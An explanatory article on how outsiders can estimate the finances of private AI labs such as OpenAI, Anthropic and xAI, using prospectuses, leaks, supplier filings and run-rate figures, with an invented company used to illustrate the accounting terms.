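# How to estimate the finances of private AI labs, and what happens to them if customers spend less

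## The private AI labs and the accounting terms needed to read them

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. The two largest that began as independent companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google and Meta run labs inside much bigger companies. Labs sell subscriptions to consumers and businesses. They also charge software developers to use their models directly, usually per token, the small unit of text (a short word or a piece of a longer one) in which a model reads and writes. Labs spend most of this money on computing, both to train new models and to run finished ones for users (called inference). The biggest labs spend tens of billions of dollars a year in total. For most of their history, they have spent more than customers paid them, and investors have covered the difference.

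For some labs, the public knows how large that difference is and how long investors will have to keep covering it, but for others people can only guess.

### Which labs publish accounts

OpenAI has not yet published its accounts. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the American public, but had made no final decision on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). That month Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that OpenAI's filing would probably be public by the time Anthropic sold its shares, but it was not. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*), and on 1 December EconoTimes'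 *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) narrowed that to the first half of the year. Until then the public has only leaks to go on. In June the blogger Ed Zitron and the *Financial Times* reported OpenAI's 2025 results from a leak, and Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, was wary of relying on figures that the company had not itself released.

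Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, does publish accounts. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) called it the first major AI lab to become a publicly traded company, which is true only if the Chinese developer Z.ai, which already had a market value of about $66 billion in September, does not count as major. The rocket company SpaceX absorbed xAI, which makes Grok, in February 2026 and then listed in June. Outsiders therefore see xAI's results only within SpaceX's accounts, in whatever detail SpaceX separates them from rockets and satellites. Google's and Meta's labs are in much the same position.

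The smaller labs mostly keep their finances private. The French lab Mistral, which is still unlisted, announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. DeepSeek, in China, is also unlisted and is valued at around $74 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Moonshot, the Chinese lab that makes the Kimi models, reportedly filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing at the start of September (TechNode, *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing*, 2026). A week later, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) attributed a possible second listing in Shanghai partly to the lab's need for cash. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former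 chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has raised its money privately and appears to have published no accounts. The same seems to be true of Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati started in 2025.

### What a listing brings into the open

A US company whose shares do not trade publicly generally does not have to publish its financial statements. Large investors usually get them by contract and agree to keep them confidential. The main exception is that a company with more than $10 million in assets must start reporting publicly once 2,000 people hold a class of its shares, or once 500 people who are neither wealthy nor professional investors do. Staff who received shares as pay do not count toward either number. When a private company sells new shares, it normally files a short notice, called Form D, that lists the sum raised. The form also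 has a box for revenue, but the company may decline to disclose it.

A confidential draft tells outsiders little. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, read it and send comments, and the company revises it. When Anthropic announced its own draft in June 2026, the notice was two short paragraphs long and contained no financial figures. A company must make the document public at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October, 24 days before trading began. If OpenAI follows a similar schedule, its accounts could stay private until a few weeks before it lists.

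Most of that document is the prospectus, which for a company of this size must contain three years of audited results. It must also cover the months since the last audit, the company's debts and large contracts, its dealings with insiders, and any customer that accounts for at least 10% of revenue. The prospectus then describes the company's risks, which took up 94 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

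A prospectus is still open to question. The auditor vouches only for the full years. The results for the first nine months of 2026 in Anthropic's updated filing are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and the first public version left out the third quarter. The SEC reviews a prospectus but does not endorse it, and the cover carries the standard warning that the regulator has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". But a company that misstates its accounts in a prospectus faces lawsuits and worse, unlike one that gives a journalist a wrong figure.

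### One invented lab, from sales to runway

The terms are easier to learn on a company with round numbers. Acme AI does not exist. Its year went like this:

| Acme AI, one year | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Recognized revenue | 10 |
| Cost of revenue | −4 |
| Gross profit | 6 |
| Research, including 8 of computing | −11 |
| Sales and marketing | −2 |
| Administration | −1 |
| Operating loss | −8 |
| Change in value of convertible notes | −12 |
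| Net loss | −20 |

Recognized revenue is the sales a company counts in a period under accounting rules. Acme counts a sale when it delivers the service, which may not be when the cash arrives. Its monthly sales rose from about $0.4 billion in January to $1.25 billion in December, for a total of $10 billion over the year. Its run rate, also called annualized revenue, is December's sales multiplied by twelve, or $15 billion. This figure reflects the pace of sales in December, and customers have not paid Acme that much in any year. A headline that compares the run rate with the past year's costs makes any fast-growing lab's finances look better than they were.

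Some of Acme's customers buy its models through a cloud company. They paid this reseller $2 billion, and it kept $0.4 billion and passed the rest to Acme. Acme uses net reporting, so it counted only the $1.6 billion it received as revenue. Under gross reporting, it would count the full $2 billion as revenue and the reseller's share as a cost. Its total revenue would rise from $10 billion to $10.4 billion, but its loss would stay the same.

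Cost of revenue is the cost of delivering what the company sold. For Acme that is $4 billion, of which $3.5 billion is inference for paying customers. This leaves $6 billion of its $10 billion in revenue, a gross margin of 60 percent. That margin depends partly on judgment about how to classify costs. Acme spent another $1 billion on inference for users of its free version, which it counts as marketing. Counting it as cost of revenue would cut the gross margin to 50 percent, even though Acme's total spending would be the same.

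Calculating a margin from a lab's total computing bill, which leaks more often, can also give a badly wrong answer. Acme's computing for paying customers, free users and research cost $12.5 billion in total, or $1.25 for every dollar of revenue, but its gross margin is 60 percent. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives the same caution about Anthropic's published ratio of revenue to computing, which covers more than serving customers.

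The operating loss is the amount by which running costs, including research, exceed revenue, before financing items and tax. Companies often also publish an adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some costs, usually the shares they give staff as pay. Acme paid its staff $2 billion in shares, so its adjusted loss is $6 billion. Each company decides what to leave out, so two labs' adjusted figures may not be comparable.

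Net loss also includes everything else, which at a young lab can be much larger than the gain or loss from running the business. Acme once borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares later. During the year investors came to value Acme much more highly, so the shares it owes the noteholders became worth $12 billion more. Accounting rules can require a company to treat that increase as a loss, even though no cash left the company. Acme's interest payments and interest income cancel out, and it owes no tax.

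Cash burn is the cash a company uses up beyond what it takes in, before new funding. Acme's operating loss of $8 billion includes $2 billion of pay in shares, which used no cash, and $1 billion of depreciation, the yearly share of the cost of servers it paid for in earlier years. Customers also paid $1 billion in advance for next year's service, which is cash in hand but not yet revenue. Subtracting these three amounts from the loss leaves $4 billion of cash used by operations. Acme also spent $6 billion on new servers, almost none of which appears in this year's loss because the accounts spread the cost over the years the machines will run. Its total burn was therefore $10 billion. Journalists use "burn" for either number, and if it's unclear whether a figure includes equipment, it could be too low by more than half.

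So the same company in the same year lost $8 billion or $20 billion, or burned $10 billion, depending on the measure. In real accounts, the measures can differ even more. For the first half of 2026, by Parekh's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million, an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion, a net loss of $80.7 billion that came mostly from revaluing notes, and $3.9 billion in cash from operations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the company profitable based on the cash figure. It was profitable on that measure, but cash from operations excludes spending on equipment.

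Cash matters most to whether a lab survives. Runway is how long available cash lasts at a given rate of burn. Acme ended the year with $30 billion in the bank and burns $10 billion a year, so its runway is three years. This estimate is unreliable if the burn rate changes, and a doubling would cut Acme's runway to eighteen months.

### Why a lab is not an ordinary software company

Each answer from an AI model takes computing that somebody has to pay for, whereas a firm that sells payroll software writes it once and can then add a customer at very little cost. A customer's use can also grow without any new users, because an agent (a model carrying out a long task by itself) may use more computing each time it reads a file, makes a change or runs a test.

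Falling prices can therefore hurt a lab's gross margin even when its revenue holds steady. An interviewee in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* argued that Anthropic can make up for falling prices if use grows faster than the price per token declines. That is true of revenue, but the extra tokens also cost money to produce. Suppose Acme halves its prices and customers respond by using twice as many tokens. Revenue stays at $10 billion, but the inference bill for paying customers doubles to $7 billion, and gross margin drops from 60 percent to 25 percent unless Acme has found a way to run its models more cheaply. Labs have kept finding such ways, so the effect on margin depends on whether the price of a token falls faster than the cost of producing it.

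Models also go out of date quickly, which affects how to read the operating loss, because accounting rules generally make a lab count research as an expense in the year it spends the money. Suppose the model that Acme sells now cost $3 billion to train last year and has since earned $6 billion of gross profit. Taken alone, that model has paid for itself. The operating loss comes from the $11 billion Acme spent on research this year, much of it on successors. A defender of Acme would call that spending an investment, comparable to building a second factory while the first one makes money.

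The comparison works only if Acme could stop building new models and keep its customers, and there is reason to doubt that. According to Sacra, companies often pay for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and shift work between them as new releases change which is better at a given task. Sacra does not estimate how much work moves. If the practice is widespread, a lab that paused its research would soon lose revenue, so most of its research spending would be closer to a running cost than an investment.

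Finally, a lab has to order computing capacity years before it knows what it will sell, because data centers and their power supply take that long to build. It can wait and rent capacity on short-term contracts, but Anthropic told investors, in a passage that Rijo quoted, that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on those rentals and on a large non-cash charge for matching donations. A lab that orders early risks having to pay for capacity it doesn't need. A contract to buy or lease computing in future years is called a compute commitment, and some of Anthropic's run as late as 2045. If the contract is take-or-pay, the lab owes the money whether or not it uses the machines.

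Acme has signed take-or-pay contracts for $10 billion of computing a year over the next six years. None of that $60 billion is in the table above, because Acme has not yet received the service. Acme's own customers have contracted for $3 billion that Acme has not yet recognized as revenue, an amount called remaining performance obligations. The other $57 billion has to come from sales that Acme has not made yet, or from investors.

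## Finding the evidence and judging how far to trust it

Nobody outside OpenAI has a table for it like the one for Acme, so an outsider has to assemble one from documents that other people wrote for other purposes. How useful each document is depends on what penalty its author faces for a wrong number, and on how closely the number measures what the reader wants to know. Microsoft faces heavy penalties for errors in its filings, but they cover only its own dealings with OpenAI. A leaked slide may cover all of OpenAI, but its author may face no penalty for errors.

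### The kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest

A lab's published, audited accounts are the best evidence. Where there are none, the most trustworthy numbers usually come from **filings by suppliers and shareholders**. Listed companies must keep disclosing large customers, investments and contracts after their prospectus, under the same threat of lawsuits. Anyone can search the SEC's free database, EDGAR, for a lab's name, though a company may hide a customer behind a label such as "Customer B". The usual mistake is to read too much into these filings. One supplier's sales to a lab are only part of that lab's costs, and the supplier's financial year may not match the calendar year (Microsoft's runs from July to June).

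**Leaked audited accounts** are the best guide to a lab's total costs because they cover the whole company and an auditor has checked them. They would rank first instead of second if readers could see them. The leaker chooses which pages to hand over, the reporter may misread a line, and the article rarely includes the notes that explain one-off items.

**Court records** come next. Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, and companies don't write internal emails for the public. But lawyers pick the evidence that helps their side, and a sworn statement can be true and still mislead. If Acme's finance chief swore that the company had earned "more than $12 billion" since it began, a reader might take $12 billion as the total, but the statement would also be true if the total were $20 billion. The records may also be years old by the time a judge unseals them.

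Another source is **investor documents that reporters have seen**, such as the slides a lab shows when it raises money. The past results in these documents are usually reliable, because lying to investors is fraud. The forecasts are more newsworthy but much less reliable, because the lab wrote them to sell shares. The lab also chooses how to define its figures, as Acme did when it left the cost of free users out of its gross margin.

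**Company announcements** rank lower still, because a lab can publish a number when it looks good and stop when it doesn't. Targets are the least reliable announcements. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reported that, on SpaceX's first earnings call as a listed company, the finance chief carefully presented a $100 billion run rate by December as a target. Musk cut in to say that SpaceX would get there "if we basically did nothing". *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) later reported revenue of $14.6 billion for July to September 2026, which works out to a run rate of about $58 billion. SpaceX has to publish results every quarter, so its investors could check the claim within months, but a private lab may never publish the results needed to check its targets.

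**Card-spending and usage panels** track a sample of customers and use it to estimate totals. They can give early evidence that consumers are canceling subscriptions, but they measure total revenue poorly because large companies pay by invoice and a person who subscribes through an iPhone app may appear in the data as a customer of Apple. Usage data is an even less reliable measure of revenue, since many users pay nothing.

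**Estimates from chips and data centers** come last. An analyst uses power supplies or satellite photographs to estimate how many chips a lab uses, then multiplies by a guess at the rental price. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX shows how large the error can be. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, Anthropic gets all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, that would cost about $480 million a month. The actual fee is $1.25 billion, partly because the deal also includes capacity at a second site, Colossus 2, which a count of the chips at the first site would have missed. Such estimates are more useful as an upper limit, since no lab can use more computing than exists.

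### Anthropic's rent in SpaceX's prospectus

SpaceX made that fee public in its prospectus on 20 May 2026, when Anthropic still kept its accounts private. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison posted the relevant passage the same day (Willison (2026)). Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. Either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. An Anthropic spokesperson then confirmed the monthly figure to Business Insider, so both the buyer and the seller have stated it.

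The right figure for the contract depends on what is being estimated. An estimate of Anthropic's running costs should use $15 billion a year, starting in July 2026, while an estimate of what it is bound to pay should use about $3.75 billion, which is 90 days of the full fee. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) used the three-year total in its headline and mentioned the exit clause in the text. That total is twelve times the amount Anthropic is bound to pay, and Anthropic will owe it only if neither side ends the contract early.

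SpaceX's later results provide a check on the clause. In the quarter to June, an unnamed "Customer B", which The Next Web took to be Anthropic, accounted for 19.5 percent of SpaceX's $7.8 billion of revenue, or about $1.5 billion. At the full rate, Anthropic would have owed $2.5 billion for May and June, so $1.5 billion fits a reduced fee. SiliconANGLE reported that all the cloud agreements SpaceX signed that quarter brought in $1.6 billion. The small amount left for other customers is also plausible, because Google, the other big customer, signed only in June.

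SiliconANGLE put the contracted sales under those agreements at $14.1 billion. That is less than a third of $45 billion, so SpaceX cannot be counting three full years of Anthropic's rent. It is presumably counting only the part that the notice period makes binding.

SpaceX had a motive to make the deal look good, because it was about to sell shares and its AI business had lost $6.4 billion the year before. Readers therefore have reason to be careful with its claim, which The Deep Dive quoted, that the deal was a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity". A company with spare data centers may have built too many. The fee is more reliable because Anthropic confirmed it. The larger problem for an outsider is that Anthropic also rents from other suppliers, which SpaceX's prospectus doesn't cover.

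### OpenAI's losses in Microsoft's accounts

Microsoft is both a shareholder in OpenAI and a supplier to it, and both roles affect its accounts. As a shareholder it uses the equity method, under which an investor with influence over a company, but not control, adds its share of that company's profit or loss to its own results. This was little help to outsiders for the year to June 2025 because Microsoft put the losses into a larger line without a breakdown, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's OpenAI losses hidden as part of $4.7 billion 'other' expense* explained.

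The next quarter was better. The document to find is Microsoft's 10-Q, the quarterly report that listed US companies file, dated 30 October 2025 and covering July to September. Usvyatsky and McKenna (2025), in *Microsoft starts talking about OpenAI*, quoted the note in which Microsoft places its share of OpenAI's result under "other income (expense), net". The loss for the quarter was $4.1 billion. An analyst at the research firm Bernstein, Firoz Valliji, used it to estimate OpenAI's whole loss, and Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter* went through the reasoning. Microsoft owned 32.5 percent of OpenAI at the time, so:

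$4.1 billion ÷ 0.325 = $12.6 billion

This calculation needs the pre-tax loss and the stake Microsoft held during the quarter. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release gives OpenAI's effect on the same quarter as $3.086 billion, but that figure is after tax, and dividing it by 32.5 percent gives a loss of only $9.5 billion. Dividing the pre-tax loss by 27 percent gives $15.2 billion, but Microsoft's stake fell to 27 percent only when OpenAI restructured in late October, after the quarter had ended. Even 32.5 percent is approximate, because, as Usvyatsky and McKenna noted, it excludes the effect of OpenAI's recent funding rounds. The true share may therefore have been lower and the implied loss higher.

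It is harder to tell what kind of loss the $12.6 billion is. Microsoft books its share of OpenAI's net result, including non-cash items. OpenAI's leaked accounts show an operating loss of $20.9 billion for all of 2025, an average of $5.2 billion a quarter. They also show a $41.6 billion loss from revaluing convertible interests and warrants, much like the loss on Acme's notes. If some of that revaluation fell between July and September, it may account for much of the $12.6 billion. The leaked accounts don't break the figures down by quarter, so outsiders can't subtract it.

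Karl Keirstead, an analyst at the bank UBS, suggested on Microsoft's earnings call that $4.1 billion was too large to be only a share of OpenAI's losses. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, replied that the entire increase came from Microsoft's percentage of those losses. Her answer rules out a one-off change on Microsoft's side, but not a revaluation within OpenAI's own loss.

The method failed in the following quarter. Microsoft (2026) reported a net *gain* of $7.6 billion from OpenAI for October to December 2025. Dividing that by 27 percent would mean that OpenAI earned $28 billion in three months, more than twice its revenue for the whole year. The gain came mainly from the restructuring, and Microsoft called it a "dilution gain" in a later tax note.

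An investor can record a dilution gain when a company it partly owns sells new shares to others. For example, if an investor owns 30 percent of a company with $10 billion of net assets, it records its stake at $3 billion. If new investors then put in $20 billion and the first investor's share falls to 25 percent, its recorded stake rises to 25 percent of $30 billion, or $7.5 billion. The first investor records a gain of $4.5 billion, although it sold nothing and the company earned nothing.

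An investor's accounts can understate a company's losses too. Under the equity method, an investor generally stops booking losses once they have used up the value of its stake, so the company can keep losing money while the investor reports no further loss. Microsoft booked a gain of $207 million from OpenAI for July to September 2026. Dividing that by Microsoft's share of OpenAI implies that OpenAI made a quarterly profit of about $0.8 billion, but that estimate is unsafe to rely on without knowing what else went into the gain. The calculation is useful only for a quarter with no restructuring or new funding, and even then it estimates net loss, not cash burn.

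Microsoft's sales to OpenAI are better evidence, because they need no division and contain no revaluations. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, found $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in Microsoft's filing for the same quarter. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) compared that with $24.1 billion for the whole year to June. Both figures include a share of OpenAI's revenue as well as payments for computing, and they leave out OpenAI's payments to other suppliers. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June. That is only about 66 days of purchases at the quarter's rate, which is not alarming for a large business customer, though the increase might look like a sign that OpenAI is falling behind on its bills.

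### When many articles repeat one leak

The leaked accounts that helped to test the Microsoft calculation came from one source. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*, Zitron published figures from audited documents and wrote that the *Financial Times* had independently verified them. Days later Garfinkle reported revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Her figures match Zitron's exactly, and she credited Zitron and the *Financial Times*. Separate estimates of a private company's losses would almost never agree to the nearest $10 million, so articles that match this closely nearly always share a source, whether or not they name it.

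A reader can find out how many sources support a figure by tracing each credit back to a document and counting documents instead of articles. Thurrott took the $12 billion loss from *The Wall Street Journal*, which took it from Valliji, who calculated it from Microsoft's filing, so all three published the same estimate. dasTECHNO, which labels its article as AI-assisted, credited TechCrunch for the figures in Microsoft's filing. That secondhand credit does little harm because anyone can check the filing, but OpenAI's accounts are not public. The *Financial Times*' check makes it much less likely that Zitron invented or misread the numbers, but both relied on the same documents.

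Checking the original document also catches errors in secondhand accounts. The Innovation Attorney, a newsletter, wrote that SpaceX's AI segment produced 6.7 percent of the company's 2025 revenue. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, reading the same prospectus, put the segment at $3.2 billion, or 17 percent (Tunguz). Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) gave SpaceX's total revenue as $18.67 billion, which supports Tunguz's percentage. The lower figure may leave out advertising on the social network X, but a reader who copied it without checking would understate the segment's share by a factor of more than two.

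Zitron also has a financial interest in the story, because he sells a newsletter fiercely critical of AI companies and advertised it at the top and bottom of the article. His headline compares a net loss of $5.09 billion in 2024 with $38.53 billion in 2025, a rise of nearly eightfold. Most of that rise comes from the revaluation. The operating loss, which he also printed, grew about 2.4 times. A sensible reader would use his figures but disregard his headline, especially since he admitted that he could not explain some of the adjustments between the figures.

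Microsoft's filings are a better test of the leak than Zitron's character. He reported that OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft came to $17.2 billion in calendar 2025. Microsoft later reported $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI for the twelve months to June 2026. If growth between the two periods was steady, it was about 18 percent a quarter. At that pace, OpenAI would have paid Microsoft about $9 billion in the quarter to September 2026, and Microsoft reported $10 billion. Microsoft had published neither of its figures when the leak appeared in June, so a forger could not have copied them. The two companies may not count exactly the same items, and the test covers only the Microsoft lines in the accounts. Still, the figures fit well enough that the leak deserves more trust than Garfinkle gave it in June.

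### How thin the evidence gets for smaller labs

No leak of that quality has appeared for the smaller labs, and for most of them the only figures are sums raised or valuations.

| Lab | Dated figure | Kind of source | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | $7.56 billion of revenue for SpaceX's whole AI segment, July to September 2026 | Parent company's quarterly results | The segment's sales, and a loose ceiling on xAI's own |
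| Mistral | €3 billion raised, September 2026 | Company announcement | New cash, but not revenue or losses |
| Moonshot | About $3 billion sought in a Hong Kong listing, September 2026 | Press report of a confidential filing | That it wants cash, but not how fast it spends |
| DeepSeek | Valuation of about $74 billion, 2026 | Press report | What investors hope for |
| Safe Superintelligence | $2 billion raised at a $32 billion valuation, April 2025 | *Financial Times* report | A rough limit on spending up to then |
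| Thinking Machines | $2 billion raised at a $12 billion valuation, July 2025 | Company announcement and press reports | A rough limit on spending up to then |

xAI has the best source of the six, and its own revenue is still hard to find. SpaceX's AI segment, which it now calls Super Intelligence, contains xAI, X, the data centers that SpaceX rents out and a coding tool called Cursor, which it bought for $60 billion. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) split the quarter's revenue into $538 million of advertising and $7.02 billion of everything else. If Anthropic paid its full fee for all three months, $3.75 billion of that, about half the segment's revenue, came from a competing lab.

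The quarter to June gives a tighter limit, because SpaceX had not yet completed the Cursor purchase. The segment took in $2.56 billion, of which $1.6 billion came from new cloud agreements, leaving $0.96 billion. If advertising brought in about as much as it did in the following quarter, then Grok, subscriptions to X and anything else the segment sold together brought in roughly $0.4 billion. The estimate can't be much more precise, because SpaceX's prospectus has no separate figure for Grok subscriptions or for xAI's sales to developers, as The Innovation Attorney pointed out.

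xAI's losses are just as hard to isolate. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) took its headline from an operating loss for 2025 that also includes X. "Burned" is the wrong word for it, since Tunguz listed another $12.7 billion of spending on equipment. In the quarter to June 2026 the segment's operating loss was $1.26 billion. For the quarter to September, SpaceX reported $2.79 billion of operating income, of which $2.37 billion came from its satellite internet business. That leaves about $0.4 billion for AI and rockets together. The rocket business lost $542 million in the previous quarter, and if it lost money again, the AI segment must have made an operating profit. With so much of its revenue coming from rent, that would say little about whether Grok pays its way. The segment also spent $16.4 billion on equipment in those three months.

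DeepSeek has made one detailed disclosure, a calculation published in March 2025 for a single day of running its models. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would have cost $87,072, and charging every token at the price of its R1 model would have brought in $562,027. The resulting "545 percent" profit margin became a widely repeated but misleading statistic, even though DeepSeek had said that its real revenue was much lower because many users paid nothing and others paid lower prices. The calculation is decent evidence of what it cost DeepSeek to serve a token in early 2025, but it can't be used to estimate the company's revenue, then or now.

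The funding figures for Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines are more than a year old, and either lab may have raised more since. A lab with few sales and no large debts cannot have spent more cash than it raised from investors. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, including an earlier $1 billion, so its total burn up to then was less than that. Its actual burn and its runway are unknown.

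## Estimating revenue from a run rate

Private labs seldom publish annual revenue, but they often announce or leak run rates, so an outsider usually has to start from one. To convert a run rate to revenue, the outsider needs to know how the lab calculated it and which sales the lab counted, and then correct for growth.

### How labs build a run rate

The simplest method is to multiply one month's sales by twelve, as Acme did with December. A lab can also multiply a quarter's sales by four. If Acme's monthly sales rose in equal steps through the year, October to December brought in about $3.5 billion, so this method gives a run rate of $14 billion instead of $15 billion. The quarterly estimate is lower because it includes earlier months, when Acme was selling less, but one unusually good month distorts it less.

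Multiplying one month's revenue by 12 gives a run rate that depends on the length of the month. A lab with steady daily sales would seem to grow 11 percent between a 28-day February and March. OpenAI avoided the problem by multiplying four weeks' revenue by 13, according to Muppidi (2026) in *Dealmaker*, a newsletter from The Information.

Anthropic does the same for usage sales, meaning what customers pay per token. For subscriptions, it takes the monthly revenue from those active on the day of the calculation and multiplies it by twelve. Willison (2026) posted a very similar description by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, but both reporters relied on an unnamed person, possibly the same one. When subscriptions are growing, a count on the last day gives a slightly higher figure than a four-week average would. This method also assumes that everyone who subscribes today will still be paying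 in a year or will have been replaced by someone else.

OpenAI's method may have since moved closer to Anthropic's. In December, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) described the method as adding revenue from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage from recent data. Either OpenAI changed its method after March or one of the two descriptions is imprecise. The difference could matter because a projection may assume usage will keep rising, whereas multiplying by 13 assumes it will stay the same.

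### How $50 billion became $70 billion

In mid-August 2026 OpenAI's run rate was above $40 billion, about double its level at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). On 29 September Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the run rate was nearing $70 billion and that enterprise sales had more than doubled since July. That would have been a rise of almost $30 billion in about six weeks. Other outlets repeated the $70 billion figure.

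On 8 October the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its run rate was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. Technology shares fell that day. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, then corrected the earlier story. The higher figure was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's sales by counting everything that customers paid its cloud partners, so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's. An unnamed source gave the same explanation in Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, and put the gross figure at $68 billion. (Wheatley dated that figure to August, which looks like a mistake, since the reports from August say $40 billion.)

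*OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) collects conflicting accounts of who produced the higher number. The *Financial Times* blamed "attempts by OpenAI's own investors to produce a direct comparison" with Anthropic, and a source told CNN that the number did not come from OpenAI. But Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the number to investors at a separate event, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) also attributed it to the company. The Information traced it to one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the run rate had grown 70 percent between the end of June and the end of September.

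Partner sales could explain most of the $18 billion gap between $50 billion and $68 billion. In April, *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that gross counting would add as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate. Wheatley reported that OpenAI's enterprise run rate then grew 107 percent in the third quarter. If partner sales grew as fast, the amount added by gross counting could have reached about $17 billion.

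Increasing the $40 billion reported in August by Friar's 70 percent also gives exactly $68 billion. That would be wrong, because the 70 percent started from June, when the run rate was lower. No report says that the investor did this, and the match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to treat the $68 billion as a careful measurement of gross sales.

On 9 October Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected a run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of December. A search for "OpenAI $70 billion" therefore finds both this forecast and a gross figure for September. At the end of November the run rate was still about $50 billion, according to Landymore.

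### One $100 sale, counted both ways

Suppose a company pays a cloud provider $100 to use Acme's model. The provider keeps $20 and passes $80 to Acme, which spends $40 on inference.

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Inference | −$40 | −$40 |
| Gross profit | $60 | $40 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 50% |
| Provider's share, as a sales and marketing cost | −$20 | – |
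| Profit on the sale | $40 | $40 |

Gross reporting raises both revenue and the gross margin. The margin rises because the provider's share is counted under sales and marketing, which is deducted after gross profit is calculated. Anthropic counts its cloud partners' shares this way, according to Muppidi.

Under US accounting rules, a company that controls a service before the customer receives it is the "principal" in the sale and must count the full price as revenue. A company that only arranges for someone else to provide the service is an "agent" and must count only its fee. Accountants judge who has control using evidence such as who must put things right if the service fails and who sets the price. This takes judgment, and contracts differ. The accounting professor Francine McKenna said in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that two companies with the same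 business model can reach different conclusions.

Anthropic considers itself the principal and treats Amazon, Google and Microsoft as distributors, so it reports sales through them gross. OpenAI considered Microsoft the principal for sales through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, because Microsoft directly controlled the service and had exclusive rights to use OpenAI's technology, according to Muppidi's source. OpenAI therefore reported only the 20 percent that Microsoft passed on. It counted $20 of a $100 sale, while Anthropic would have counted the full $100.

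The choice of method changes OpenAI's figures much more than Anthropic's because OpenAI's share was so small. A source told Axios that net reporting would cut Anthropic's run rate by only about 6 to 10 percent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* puts the payments to cloud partners at roughly a tenth of projected revenue.

As of March, though, OpenAI reported only some of its revenue net. It also owed Microsoft 20 percent of its own revenue, and it reported that revenue before subtracting Microsoft's share. If a customer paid OpenAI $100 for ChatGPT, OpenAI reported $100 in revenue, although $20 of it went to Microsoft.

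Dina reported that OpenAI stopped receiving its share of Azure sales around April, when it revised its agreement with Microsoft, yet the August figure of more than $40 billion still included that money. If the $70 billion figure also included Azure sales, some of it came from purchases that no longer earned OpenAI anything. A gross figure can help compare how much customers spend on each lab's models, but the net figure is a better guide to whether OpenAI can pay its bills.

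### Correcting for growth

Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four gives the average annual run rate during that quarter. If a lab is growing, its run rate at the end of the quarter is higher than this average, and the difference can be calculated from the growth rate.

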